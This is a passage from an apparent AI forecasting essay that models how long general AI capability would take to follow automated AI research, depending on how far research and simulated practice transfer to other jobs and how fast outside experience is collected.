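This assumes that the two kinds of progress happen one after the other, so it overstates the delay if they can overlap. The table gives *T* for *G* = 10 and *s* = 10. A tenth of the progress depends on outside experience if research and simulated practice transfer strongly to other jobs, and six tenths if they transfer weakly.

| Transfer | Experience collected at today's pace | Experience collected three times as fast |
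|---|---|---|
| Strong (*f* = 0.1) | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| Weak (*f* = 0.6) | 6.4 years | 2.4 years |

If AI research became automated at the end of 2027 and experience were collected at today's pace, general capability would arrive in late 2029 with strong transfer or in 2034 with weak transfer. Even if no progress depended on outside experience, the gap between automated research and general capability would be a year. The AI Futures Project's gap of a few months would be possible only if AI needed fewer years of further progress, or if automated research went much more than ten times as fast and hardly depended on outside experience.

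Weak transfer could also delay the AI researcher. If practice on scored tasks didn't teach a model to choose good questions, companies would have to find another way to teach it, and both milestones would come later. If the AI researcher arrived at the end of 2033 and transfer to other jobs was also weak, general capability would arrive in 2040. Erdil's median is also 2040, though he reached it differently.

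If transfer is weak, making the automated researchers faster would barely shorten the wait. If they worked at 100 times today's speed instead of 10, it would fall only from 6.4 years to 6.0. Collecting experience three times as fast would shorten it by four years, so a company in that position would gain more from putting its agents to work in other people's businesses than from speeding up its research.
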